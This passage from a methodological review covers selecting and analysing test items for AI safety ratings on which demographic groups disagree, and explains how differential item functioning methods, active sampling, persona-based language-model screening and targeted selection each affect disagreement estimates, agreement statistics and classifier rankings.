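Shrinkage can also help with small groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for comparing how groups respond to the same item, describes models that estimate results for combinations of characteristics. Such a model first predicts how, say, young South Asian women will respond from the separate effects of age, ethnicity and gender. It then moves the group's own result towards that prediction, and further if the group has few members. This makes the estimates more stable,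 but it can also hide a small group whose views really are unusual.

### Strict groups and divisive items

Even a gap that fresh raters confirm can have two explanations. One group may object to that item in particular, or it may simply be stricter about everything. In DIVE, Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 when asked how harmful the images were to them, on a scale from 0 to 4, while White raters gave 0.77. Some of the pairs that Black raters flagged and others passed may therefore reflect a generally lower threshold for calling an image harmful. That explanation fits Latinx raters less well. They flagged about as many "bias" pairs, but their average score was 0.90, slightly below the average for all five ethnic groups. (When asked about harm to others, they were slightly above it.)

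Test designers have long faced a similar problem. If girls do worse than boys on one mathematics question, the question may be unfair, or the girls who took the test may have been weaker at mathematics in general. To distinguish these cases, designers check for *differential item functioning*, which means that people from different groups have different chances of giving a certain answer even when they are equal in whatever the test measures. The same check works outside schools. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* examines whether men and women answer a question about carrying heavy objects differently after accounting for their general physical health.

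For safety ratings, general strictness takes the place of mathematical ability. In the widely used Mantel–Haenszel method, the tester sorts raters into levels by how many of the other items they flagged, and compares the groups only within each level. Here is a made-up example with 100 raters in each group and two levels:

| | Lenient, group A | Lenient, group B | Strict, group A | Strict, group B | All of A | All of B |
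|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1: raters who flag it | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 30% | 60% |
| Item 2: raters who flag it | 20 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 30% | 60% |

Both items have a 30-point gap. In both groups, 20% of lenient raters and 70% of strict raters flag item 1, so its gap exists only because group B has more strict members. On item 2, members of group B flag more often than equally strict members of group A.

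The method combines the levels into one odds ratio, using a formula that *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) gives for exam questions:

odds ratio = sum of (b₁ × a₀ ÷ n) ÷ sum of (a₁ × b₀ ÷ n)

At each level, a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of raters in groups A and B who flag the item, a₀ and b₀ are the numbers who don't, and n is the total. A ratio of 1 means that equally strict raters from the two groups respond alike. For item 1, both sums are 5.92, so the ratio is 1. For item 2, the sums are 11 and 5, so the ratio is 2.2.

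Both items are still contested, because the groups' rates differ, and a group's general strictness may reflect values that a developer should respect. If all the gaps in a test set are like the one on item 1, the developer could satisfy group B by making the system more cautious about everything. But items like item 2 show that the groups draw the line in different places depending on the content, and a single caution setting can't accommodate that.

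According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), exam designers examine the items the method picks out and decide whether to reword or remove them. A tester looking for disagreement would instead keep these items, after checking that they aren't just badly worded.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that some demographic groups distinguish broad levels of severity much as others do but rank small differences differently. On a graded scale, two groups may therefore give different scores to an item they would both call unsafe.

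A light pilot provides far too few ratings for the Mantel–Haenszel method, since ten raters can't be divided by both group and strictness. Testers with few ratings per item can instead compare types of content. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues did this with 50,000 social media comments and 10,000 annotators. Their model scores each comment for hatefulness and each annotator for severity, and they estimated severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. For a typical Black annotator, the odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For a typical white annotator, the figure was 0.97. Annotators varied widely within both groups.

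All of these methods rely on a fair measure of strictness, which is difficult to get when items are targeted. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. On three of them, equally strict members of two groups respond alike, and on the other two one group is more likely to say yes, by 0.6 and 0.8 units of log odds. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the groups respond alike on the last item, the three neutral items appear to differ by 0.8 in the opposite direction, and the group more likely to say yes appears stricter by the same amount. Both descriptions fit the ratings equally well, so the analyst can't tell from the ratings which is right.

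One way to choose between them is to assume that most items are neutral and treat the median difference as zero. That works for Wallin and Huang's example, but it would fail for a test set filled with contested items. If three of five items had a true difference of 0.8 and two had none, the median would be 0.8, and the analysis would label the three contested items neutral and the two neutral ones contested. Matching raters by the number of items they flagged has the same weakness. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that this method assumes items favoring one group cancel out those favoring the other. That is unlikely when the tester chose the items because a particular group objects to them.

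Testers can avoid this by having every rater also judge some items that weren't selected for disagreement, and measuring strictness only on those. Each DICES-350 rater judged 350 conversations, so adding 30 or 40 such items to a targeted test set would be a modest burden.

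## Choosing the next item to label with a model's predictions

In a pilot round, testers pay the same for every item in the pool, including the thousands that hardly anyone would dispute. They can spend less by fitting a statistical model to the first ratings, using it to predict which unrated items will divide the groups, and paying only for ratings of those items. They then refit the model with the new ratings and choose more items. This procedure, called *active sampling*, comes from *active learning*, a set of methods for training a classifier on as few labeled examples as possible.

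### The loop, step by step

A tester who knows each rater's group can proceed as follows:

1. Draw some items at random and have raters from every group judge them. This is the warm-up.
2. Fit a model that predicts the rate at which each group will flag any given item, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Score every unrated item with a rule, such as the size of the predicted group gap.
4. Pick the items with the highest scores, plus a few at random.
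5. Assign raters to each picked item, with enough from every group to estimate its rate.
6. Collect the ratings, add them to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Traditional active learning has no step 5. It assumes that every item has one correct label and that an infallible annotator, the "oracle", can supply it, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) explains. If that were true, it wouldn't matter who rated the item. When people legitimately disagree, the tester has to choose raters as well as items.

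Suppose four unrated items remain in a pool and group B is a 20% minority. One item is a reply that teases the user, one is a reply that suggests tea for a cough, and two are jokes, about prayer and about fasting. The warm-up included plenty of material like the first three, so each of those predictions carries as much weight as 20 ratings per group. It included little about fasting, so that prediction carries the weight of only four. The model also treats the two jokes as related and counts each rating of one as half a rating of the other. In each round, the tester picks the unrated item with the largest predicted gap and has five people from each group rate it. (For simplicity, the tester picks no random items.)

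| Item | Starting prediction (A, B) | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing reply | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Tea for a cough | 20%, 45% | 20%, 45% | 20%, 45% |
| Prayer joke | 10%, 90% | 8%, 92% | 11%, 87% |
| Fasting joke | 30%, 50% | 18%, 69% | 28%, 57% |

In round 1 the tester picks the prayer joke, which has a predicted gap of 80 points. No group A raters flag it, and all five group B raters do. Refitting the model raises the predicted gap on the fasting joke from 20 points to 51. For group B, the old prediction for the fasting joke counts as two flags in four ratings, and the prayer joke adds 2.5 flags in 2.5 ratings. The group's new predicted flag rate is therefore 4.5 out of 6.5, or 69%.

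The fasting joke now ranks above the reply about tea, so the tester picks it in round 2. Two of the five raters in each group flag it. The predicted gap falls to 29 points, and the prediction for the prayer joke becomes slightly less extreme. The tester picks the reply about tea next.

An item's ratings play no part in picking it, so they give a fair estimate of its gap. If the tester then keeps only the items with large measured gaps, the estimates are no longer fair, and new raters have to confirm the gaps, as they do after a pilot.

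### Four scoring rules

Step 3 decides what the loop finds. Here are the scores of the same four items under four rules, based on the starting predictions:

| Item | Ordinary uncertainty (bits) | Predicted overall disagreement | Predicted group gap | Expected reduction of uncertainty about the gap (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing reply | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0 points | 48 |
| Tea for a cough | 0.86 | 0.188 | 25 points | 39 |
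| Prayer joke | 0.47 | 0.192 | 80 points | 17 |
| Fasting joke | 0.94 | 0.224 | 20 points | 511 |

*Ordinary uncertainty* is the usual rule in active learning. It scores a prediction by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model predicts a rater's answer with certainty and 1 when it predicts a 50% chance of a flag. The table gives this score averaged over the two groups. The teasing reply gets the highest possible score, although the groups don't differ on it. The prayer joke comes last because the model's predictions for both groups are quite confident, and the score doesn't reflect that they are opposite.

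Predicted overall disagreement is the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate for all raters together. This rule also ranks the teasing reply first. The prayer joke scores higher than it did under ordinary uncertainty, but because group B is small, it scores only slightly above the reply about tea.

Of the four rules, only the predicted group gap puts the prayer joke first. But it ignores how well supported each prediction is, so an item with a poorly supported prediction of no gap goes to the bottom of the list.

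The fourth rule scores each item by how much a new batch of ratings would teach the tester about the gap. If a prediction p carries the weight of n ratings, a standard model gives it a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ (n + 1), and k further ratings should remove a fraction k ÷ (n + k) of that variance. The score is the sum of the reductions for the two groups. The fasting joke scores highest by a wide margin because its predictions are based on so little evidence. Among the other three items, whose predictions carry equal weight, the teasing reply again comes first, since ratings vary most when the true rate is near 50%. The rule therefore helps improve the model but doesn't by itself find contested items.

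A tester can combine the last two rules by adding the standard deviation of the gap to the predicted gap. The prayer joke then scores 89 points, the fasting joke 50, the reply about tea 39 and the teasing reply 15. The fasting joke moves ahead of the tea reply before anyone has rated either joke.

Gruber and colleagues also consider ordinary uncertainty unsuitable when people legitimately disagree, because high entropy may come from the task rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge. They describe an alternative, proposed by Connor Baumler and colleagues in 2023, that trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item. It then selects items for labeling where this prediction differs most from the classifier's own uncertainty. On the teasing reply, the predicted disagreement and the classifier's uncertainty would match, so the tester would stop paying for more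 ratings of an item already known to be split. But they could also match on the prayer joke, so the method avoids some unnecessary ratings but doesn't find differences between groups.

### Experiments with annotators who disagree

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) trains a language model with a separate output layer, or "head", for each annotator, and chooses which annotators should label which texts in each round. Wang and Plank tested it on 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled for hate speech by the same six people, and on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 people. The labels already existed, so they simulated the rounds by revealing a few labels at a time.

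They compared random choice with four scoring rules. *Individual-level entropy* is the uncertainty of the model's output head for one annotator. *Group-level entropy* is the uncertainty in the summed outputs of all the heads, so "group" here means the whole pool of annotators, not a social group. *Vote variance* measures how much the heads' predicted verdicts differ, and the fourth rule adds the two entropies.

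Wang and Plank recommend group-level entropy, which worked fairly well on both datasets. Vote variance looks more promising for finding contested items. Suppose three heads represent members of group A and three represent members of group B. On the prayer joke, three heads predict "no" and three predict "yes", so the variance is as high as possible. On the teasing reply, all six are near 50%, and if they all fall slightly on the same side, the variance is zero. Group-level entropy would be at or near its maximum for both items.

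The loop saved up to 70% of the labeling budget. Performance leveled off after about 25 of 90 rounds, when the loop had used about 30% of the labels. In one example, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed hate speech and false alarms, was 52.3 at that point and 55.8 after training on all the labels. The rule for choosing items explains only part of the saving. On the Brexit tweets, random choice was slightly better than group-level entropy at predicting how much annotators would disagree, and on the Gab posts no rule was clearly best at predicting the majority verdict.

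The heads can also predict only the annotators they were trained on. Wang and Plank leave open whether the model's uncertainty would match disagreement among other annotators, and a tester who plans to confirm items with new raters needs that match.

Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separated the choice of annotator from the choice of item. Their loop picks an item, then one annotator to label it. They compared picking the annotator at random with three strategies: picking the one who has most often given the rarest label so far, the one whose earlier items were least like the new item, or the one whose labeling record is least like everyone else's. They also compared these with ordinary active learning, which collects all the available labels for each chosen item.

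These are some of their results on DICES-990. Divergence measures how far the model's predicted answers are from the real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The last column is the average divergence for the 10% of raters whom the model predicts worst.

| Who rates the chosen item | Ratings saved | Divergence, all raters together | Divergence, worst-predicted raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active learning (all ratings of all items) | 0% | 0.105 | 0.479 |
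| Everyone (ordinary active learning) | 0.1% | 0.112 | 0.425 |
| A random person | 36.8% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| The person who most often gives the rarest label | 32.7% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| The person least used to such items | 35.5% | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| The person with the most unusual record | 30.0% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Choosing raters at random already saves more than a third of the ratings, so the saving comes mainly from collecting one rating at a time instead of about 70. The rule for choosing items contributed little because each round was large enough to include every conversation used for training.

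Seeking out people with unusual records improved predictions for the raters whom the model otherwise predicts worst, but made predictions for raters as a whole less accurate. It also made items look more disputed than they were. Van der Meer and colleagues compared the disagreement among the ratings collected so far with the disagreement among all the ratings of the same items. By the end, the two levels were similar for 64% of items when raters were chosen at random, but for only 17% when the loop chose the most unusual raters. A tester who lets a model pick the raters therefore shouldn't use the resulting ratings to measure how much people disagree.

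Van der Meer and colleagues also tried the method on tweets labeled for moral content and on hate-speech comments. Choosing the rater saved few additional labels on these datasets, which is unsurprising because each item had only three or four stored ratings to choose from. The tweets give a real example of the problem with selecting items by ordinary uncertainty, which made predictions for individual annotators worse early in training. They say this rule kept selecting the same tweets for more labels to reduce their entropy, although the annotators' disagreement about them was irreconcilable.

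Live annotators can have the same difficulty. *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (2017) describes a project in which 12 people labeled posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. They started with clear examples, and then the active learning loop gave them only borderline posts. After eight rounds, they had agreed on only 56% of the posts that more than one of them labeled, though their criteria had also changed during those rounds. In a later check, two annotators sometimes gave a post different labels even though both felt certain. Selecting posts by uncertainty would find such posts only by chance.

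These projects aimed to build a good classifier for less money, so none of them counted contested items. They show that using a model's predictions to choose each item can reduce the number of ratings the model needs, but no one has tested whether it also finds more gaps between groups than a pilot of the same cost.

### Models of how groups rate

The loop needs a model that predicts each group's labels, and a model with one head per annotator does so only indirectly. Several recent models predict group labels directly, although they were not designed for choosing items.

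Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict toxicity ratings from the text, the rater's group and the group that the text is about (the target group). They train one head for each rater group and one for each target group, and add their outputs. Ten rater groups and ten target groups therefore need 20 heads. Training a separate head for each pairing, such as Black raters judging comments about women, would require 100, and many pairings make up only about 1% of the available data. Gupta and colleagues report better predictions for groups on two toxicity datasets.

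In an active loop, this design would allow predictions for pairings with few ratings by using the same raters' ratings of other targets and other raters' ratings of the same target. As with shrinkage, the model can understate a small group's unusual reaction, so the item may never get a high score.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* instead uses a model that sends each prediction to a few specialized subnetworks, chosen partly by the rater's demographics. On the large toxicity dataset, the model predicted ratings better than five competing models for every demographic group. It did worse on the DICES safety ratings, where demographics predict little. Such a model is therefore likely to help a tester least where group differences are weak or irregular.

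Some datasets identify raters only by anonymous numbers, but groups can still be formed from the ratings. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate how well each pair of annotators agrees on the texts both have labeled, then cluster those who agree. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, they sorted 11 annotators into three clusters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, training on each cluster's verdicts produced better classifiers than training on majority votes or individual annotators' labels.

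A labeling loop could use such clusters instead of demographic groups, which would fit the evidence that values predict judgments better than demographics do. However, clusters formed from raters' disagreements will differ on the items used to form them, even if the raters answered at random. A gap between clusters is therefore evidence of real disagreement only on items that were not used to form the clusters.

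### Language models as stand-ins for groups

A tester with no ratings could ask a language model to answer as a member of each group would, and send human raters only the items with a large simulated gap. In the running example from the section on pilots, a pilot with five raters per group used 100,000 ratings and found about 339 of the 500 contested items, which is 295 ratings per contested item found. Suppose a model that screens well first narrows the 10,000 items to 1,000, including 260 contested ones. The same pilot on those 1,000 items would use 10,000 ratings and keep about 257 items, 176 of them contested, which is 57 ratings per contested item found.

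Published results give little reason to expect the tested models to screen items that well. Rastogi and colleagues had a small version of Google's Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, rate the DIVE images. They compared its ratings with human ratings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for identical order. Tau averaged 0.024 when the prompt didn't mention demographics and 0.23 when it included an instruction to answer as, for instance, an Asian woman of Generation X. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means that the model and the human raters order about 62% of pairs of images the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding examples of ratings to the prompt made no consistent difference.

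The improvement may also have little to do with the model's knowledge of the groups. The correlation rose by a similar amount for every age, gender and ethnic group, which could happen if the instruction to take on a role only made the model use the rating scale more sensibly. A simple control would be to give the model the wrong group's description. If its ratings matched the real group's ratings just as well, the demographic details weren't contributing.

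A screener's predictions can correlate highly with each group's flag rates and still fail to identify gaps between the groups. Suppose group A flags four items at rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and group B flags them at 20%, 50%, 55% and 95%. The true gaps are 10, 20, 5 and 25 points. A screener that predicts group A's rates exactly, and always predicts that group B's rate is 10 points higher, ranks the items correctly for both groups, so tau is 1 for each. But it predicts the same 10-point gap for every item, so its predicted gaps can't help choose which item to label next.

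Larger models gave mixed results in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Four language models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, took on demographic personas and rated items from five datasets. Llama's average error was lower than that of always guessing the dataset's mean rating on safety (0.49 compared with 0.83), toxicity and offensiveness. On politeness and on doctors' communication with patients, all four models did worse than guessing the mean. Average error is a stricter test than screening requires, because screening depends more on ranking items correctly than on predicting their exact ratings. The models' ratings did tend to rise and fall with the human ones.

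In the same project, adding simulated ratings to the training data helped on some datasets but not others. Ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than those from personas selected to represent different viewpoints, so the benefit probably didn't come from simulating particular groups accurately.

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may imitate groups better. A tester can check this by simulating groups on items that many real members have already rated, then comparing the simulated and real gaps between groups on each item.

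A stronger model could still fail by relying on stereotypes. It has learned what people commonly write about a group, which includes widely known sensitivities but omits much else. It may well predict that a joke about prayer offends religious people, but it is less likely to predict the objection in Ghana to waving with the left hand. It could also be wrong about which group objects more. For the sarcastic "brown enough" comment, it would probably predict more objections from African American raters than from the control raters, when in fact there were fewer.

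The effect on the test set can be large. Suppose 300 of the 500 contested items in the pool are of the expected kind and 200 are not. A screener that keeps 1,000 items, including 80% of the first kind, but does no better than chance on the second, will select 240 of the first and 20 of the second, which make up the 260 contested items in the calculation above. Unexpected disagreements are then 40% of the contested items in the pool but only 8% of those in the test set. Human raters can't correct this later because they never see the items the screener left out.

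### Cold starts and loops that confirm themselves

A loop also needs ratings before it can make useful predictions, which is known as the cold-start problem. Van der Meer and colleagues used a random warm-up because most of their strategies rely on what each annotator has already labeled. A warm-up, like any small random sample, finds common kinds of disagreement but easily misses rare ones.

Small groups can also have too few raters. If a tester recruits 200 people at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply about ten of them, so the tester should recruit equal numbers from each group from the start. Dividing raters by combinations of traits leaves even fewer ratings per group. In the datasets used for the demographic experts model, each combination averaged 213 ratings for toxicity but only 44 for politeness, and those were spread over thousands of texts.

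An early gap in the data can then last. If 10% of the items about food customs are contested and the warm-up includes five items on that topic, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is contested. In that case, the model will predict no disagreement about food customs, the loop will select no more items about them, and no new ratings will correct the prediction. The loop may still find many contested items about politics and religion, so the tester sees a high yield and no sign that anything is missing. The loop can miss disagreement involving a small group in the same way if the model pulls its predictions for that group towards the average.

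The random part of step 4, often called an exploration budget, remedies this problem. Suppose the tester rates 1,000 items, 200 of them chosen at random, and a tenth of the pool concerns food customs. About 20 of the random items will be about food. The chance that neither the warm-up nor these 20 items include a contested food item falls to 7%.

Exploration, or labeling some items at random, finds fewer contested items but lets the tester estimate what the loop is missing. If 30% of the model's choices and 5% of random items are contested, reserving 200 of 1,000 places for random items reduces the number of contested items found from 300 to 250. Suppose the model had given low scores to six of the ten contested items in the random sample. The loop is then probably missing more than half of the contested items in the pool, although ten items are too few for a precise figure.

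## How targeting distorts estimates of overall disagreement

If 30% of the items a loop selects are contested, compared with only 5% of the pool, contested items are six times as common in the selected set. A tester who reports the average gap in that set as the disagreement to expect in everyday use will overstate it several times over.

### The size of the bias

The tester wants the average gap over the target population of items. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the pool represents that population. Suppose also that the tester records only the size of each gap, since gaps in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. The tester then wants the average of g over the whole pool, where g is the size of the gap on an item.

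A targeted set gives a different quantity. Let π be an item's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the sampling design gave it of entering the test set. If the design fixes the size of the set in advance, the unweighted mean of the gaps in the set has the expected value

expected mean in the test set = average of (π × g) ÷ average of π

where both averages run over the whole pool. By definition, the covariance of π and g is the average of (π × g) minus the product of their separate averages. Substituting this gives

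expected mean in the test set = average gap in the pool + cov(π, g) ÷ average of π

The last term is the bias. It is zero under random selection, because every item then has the same π. It is also zero if the tester selects on something unrelated to the gap, such as text length. It is positive when items with large gaps are more likely to be selected, which is the purpose of targeting.

In the following example, a pool of 10,000 items has 5% contested ones:

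| | Items in the pool | Items in the test set | Inclusion probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 100 | 0.0105 | 0.04 |

The true average gap is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.058, or about 6 percentage points. The average gap in the test set is (300 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.04) ÷ 400 = 0.31, more than five times the true value. In the formula, the average of π is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.0124 − 0.04 × 0.058 = 0.01008, so the bias is 0.01008 ÷ 0.04 = 0.252, which equals the difference between 0.31 and 0.058.

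More ratings per item would only make the estimate of 0.31 more precise. Fresh raters would remove regression to the mean, but they would also arrive at 0.31, because that is the true average for these 400 items.

The same formula applies to overall disagreement and any other measure with one value per item. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues favored prompt-image pairs on which earlier safety labels were split. Based on the counts given earlier, two randomly chosen policy raters disagreed on about 10% of the pairs in the original collection, but about 29% of those selected for DIVE. Part of the increase is due to chance, because the same labels were used both to select the pairs and to measure disagreement.

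Even the 10% doesn't measure the rate in normal use, because the original collection came from a contest to find unsafe images. Nobody knows how likely an ordinary image request was to end up in that collection, so the formula can't be used to calculate how far off the 10% is.

### Agreement statistics depend on the mix of items

Many projects summarize disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is based on the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For yes/no ratings, the expected disagreement depends on the share of all ratings that are "yes", with a small correction for sample size (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*).

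Because both parts of the ratio depend on the items, alpha can change a great deal even if the raters don't. Take a pool with three kinds of items, which 5%, 50% or 95% of raters flag. Two raters disagree about an item of the first or last kind 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and about an item of the middle kind half of the time. Here are three test sets made from these items:

| Share of items that 5% / 50% / 95% of raters flag | Two raters agree | If one rater flags an item, a second does too | Alpha |
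|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 10 / 45 | 86% | 86% | 0.73 |
| 15 / 70 / 15 | 62% | 62% | 0.24 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 88% | 51% | 0.44 |

In the first set, the observed disagreement is 0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1355. Half of all ratings are flags, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.5, and alpha is 1 − 0.1355 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.73. A tester who fills the set with borderline items lowers alpha to about 0.24, low enough that many readers would suspect careless rating.

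The third set resembles everyday traffic, most of which hardly anyone flags. Its raters agree slightly more often than those of the first set, but alpha is much lower because, with so little to flag, they would often agree by chance. Targeting can therefore raise alpha if it adds clear violations, or lower it if it adds borderline cases.

This behavior follows from what the statistics measure. Vanbelle and colleagues define reliability as an assessment's ability to distinguish between patients within a particular population. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that the same amount of measurement error lowers reliability more when the patients are alike. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* notes that kappa, a close relative of alpha, depends on how common the trait is, which limits comparisons between studies.

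When positive results are rare, Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. The table's third column gives this figure for flags. It helps show how often raters in the third set disagree about the few items that anyone flags. But it changes with the mix of items, so it doesn't make differently built datasets comparable.

DIVE shows how much the choice of pairs alone can change alpha, even when the labels stay the same. The policy raters' verdicts have an alpha of about 0.79 over the whole original collection, but about 0.29 over the pairs that Rastogi and colleagues kept.

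This affects how to read the alpha of 0.24 for DIVE's own, demographically diverse raters. Comparing it with 0.79 would suggest that diverse raters disagree far more than professionals do, but it is only slightly below 0.29. Even the comparison with 0.29 is rough, because the professionals gave yes/no answers and the diverse raters used a five-point scale.

Raw agreement is also hard to compare across datasets. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day's posts. All three agreed on 93.4% of them. In HateXplain, a dataset built to contain a lot of hate speech, three raters chose from nearly the same categories and disagreed about roughly half of the posts. Some of this difference is due to training, since the HateDay annotators practiced on other posts until their alpha reached 0.7. But there was also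 much less to disagree about in HateDay, because under 1% of the random tweets were hateful on average.

Agreement figures from datasets built by different rules therefore can't show which raters or subjects produce more disagreement. For example, the similar alphas in the opening section, 0.27 for toxicity ratings and 0.24 for DICES, don't establish that the raters would disagree equally about the same items.

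### Comparisons between groups

Choosing test items that target one group's concerns can make that group look unusually sensitive. Suppose group A flags 60% of sexual images and 40% of stereotypes, while group B does the reverse. In a set of 80 stereotypes and 20 sexual images, A flags 44% and B flags 56%, so B appears stricter by 12 points. With 20 stereotypes and 80 sexual images, A appears stricter by the same amount, and with 50 of each, both groups flag 50%.

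The mix of harms in DIVE depends partly on how many topics each type of harm was divided into. Rastogi and colleagues aimed for 50 pairs from most combinations of harm and topic, which produced 450 pairs about bias, 300 about sexual content and 250 about violence. They estimate that a Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater for harm to themselves. They adjusted for the topic of the image, which prevents one group's raters from seeming stricter only because they saw more images on some topics. But the estimate is still an average over DIVE's topics, and a set with fewer pairs about bias might give a different figure.

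The group association index, which divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, has the same problem. In the opening section's example, 5% of the items were contested and the minority's index was 1.04. If a tester discards uncontested items at random until half the remaining items are contested, the index rises to about 1.8, although no ratings have changed.

Rastogi and colleagues found the highest cohesion values among young Black raters, with 1.39 for Generation Z and 1.30 for millennials. The lowest were 0.83, for East Asian and Latinx raters of Generation X. These values describe cohesion only on these 1,000 pairs, so young Black raters may not be the most cohesive group about another kind of harm or about everyday images.

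### Scores and rankings of AI systems

A classifier's score can also drop sharply when the classifier is tested on ordinary material instead of a targeted set. For example, a hate speech detector might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If half of the posts in a test set are hateful, 94% of the detector's flags are correct. If 0.7% are hateful, which was the average in HateDay, only 10% are correct.

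Tonneau and colleagues measured a drop of this kind using average precision, which is high when a classifier gives hateful posts higher scores than other posts. It averaged 40% on existing academic datasets but 9.4% on the random tweets. The change in prevalence alone would produce much of this drop, so it doesn't mean that the classifiers were four times worse at identifying hateful posts among the random tweets. But the academic scores were still a poor guide to how the classifiers would perform in use. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 63 datasets, nearly all of which it calls "radically unrepresentative".

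If every system's score fell by the same factor, a targeted set could still rank them correctly. But in HateDay, the ranking sometimes reversed:

| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Best open-source model | 54.9% | 11.6% |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Indonesian | Best open-source model | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |

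Perspective API is a widely used toxicity detector. Tonneau and colleagues attribute its lead on the random tweets to its developers' focus on real-world use. The open-source models may also have been trained on some of the academic datasets, which would inflate their scores on those datasets. The figures for random tweets are less certain because the samples contain few hateful posts, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one.

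Choosing items because one system gave contested answers to them distorts rankings in a different way. Suppose two chatbots each give contested answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only ten of those prompts in common. If a tester builds a set from the first chatbot's 100, the first chatbot gives contested answers to every prompt in the set and the second to only ten. The second chatbot's rate of contested answers looks ten times lower, even though the two rates are equal across all 1,000 prompts.

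Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They started with four ordinary test sets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense. To filter a set against one model, the "adversary", they trained many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of the text. They removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few items were left to remove. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

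Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest adversary. The adversary's score fell more than the other models' scores. Models dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, except for the weakest, which were already near the bottom, and none rose.

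The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for some of this. If every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can change the order. Filtering a set this heavily therefore makes it worse for telling systems apart, even if the filter treats all systems equally.

In the two test sets with labels from five annotators per item, filtering with a stronger adversary also left items on which the annotators had agreed less. Testers who look for items that are hard for a model may therefore collect disputed ones by accident. If they then score models against the majority label, the ranking depends on the items where that label is least certain. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether models can predict the whole distribution of answers.

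Items that people write to fool a particular model show a similar pattern. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers targeted RoBERTa-Large, which then scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because few such datasets exist.

### When a model selects the items and is then tested on them

Selection is circular when a tester evaluates a model or a group of raters on items that the same model or group helped to choose. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case in *WhoSaidIt*. At the language-learning company Duolingo, they built a dataset of short texts in eleven languages, labeled for what each implies about its speaker, such as being a child or a vegetarian. The disagreement is between a model and human annotators, not between social groups, but the selection problem is the same.

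Gao and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet label texts that already had human labels. They then sampled about two texts where Claude disagreed with the original label for every one where it agreed. After annotators relabeled these texts using clearer guidelines, Gao and colleagues tested four models, including Claude, on them. Claude came first on five of the nine labels.

They acknowledge "a possible circularity" and advise readers to treat Claude's scores with caution. It isn't clear whether the selection helped or hurt Claude. When Claude was wrong and the old label right, choosing the text added one of Claude's errors to the test, as in the experiments by Phang and colleagues. When the old label was wrong, the test gained a text that Claude had labelled correctly and other models might not. The second case may have been common, because for most labels the original annotators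 had missed many of the texts that deserved them, often about half.

Gao and colleagues hid Claude's answers from annotators until they had made their own judgments. This prevents annotators from copying Claude but doesn't change which texts they see. Testing three other models allows useful comparisons among those three, unless some share more of Claude's errors than others do.

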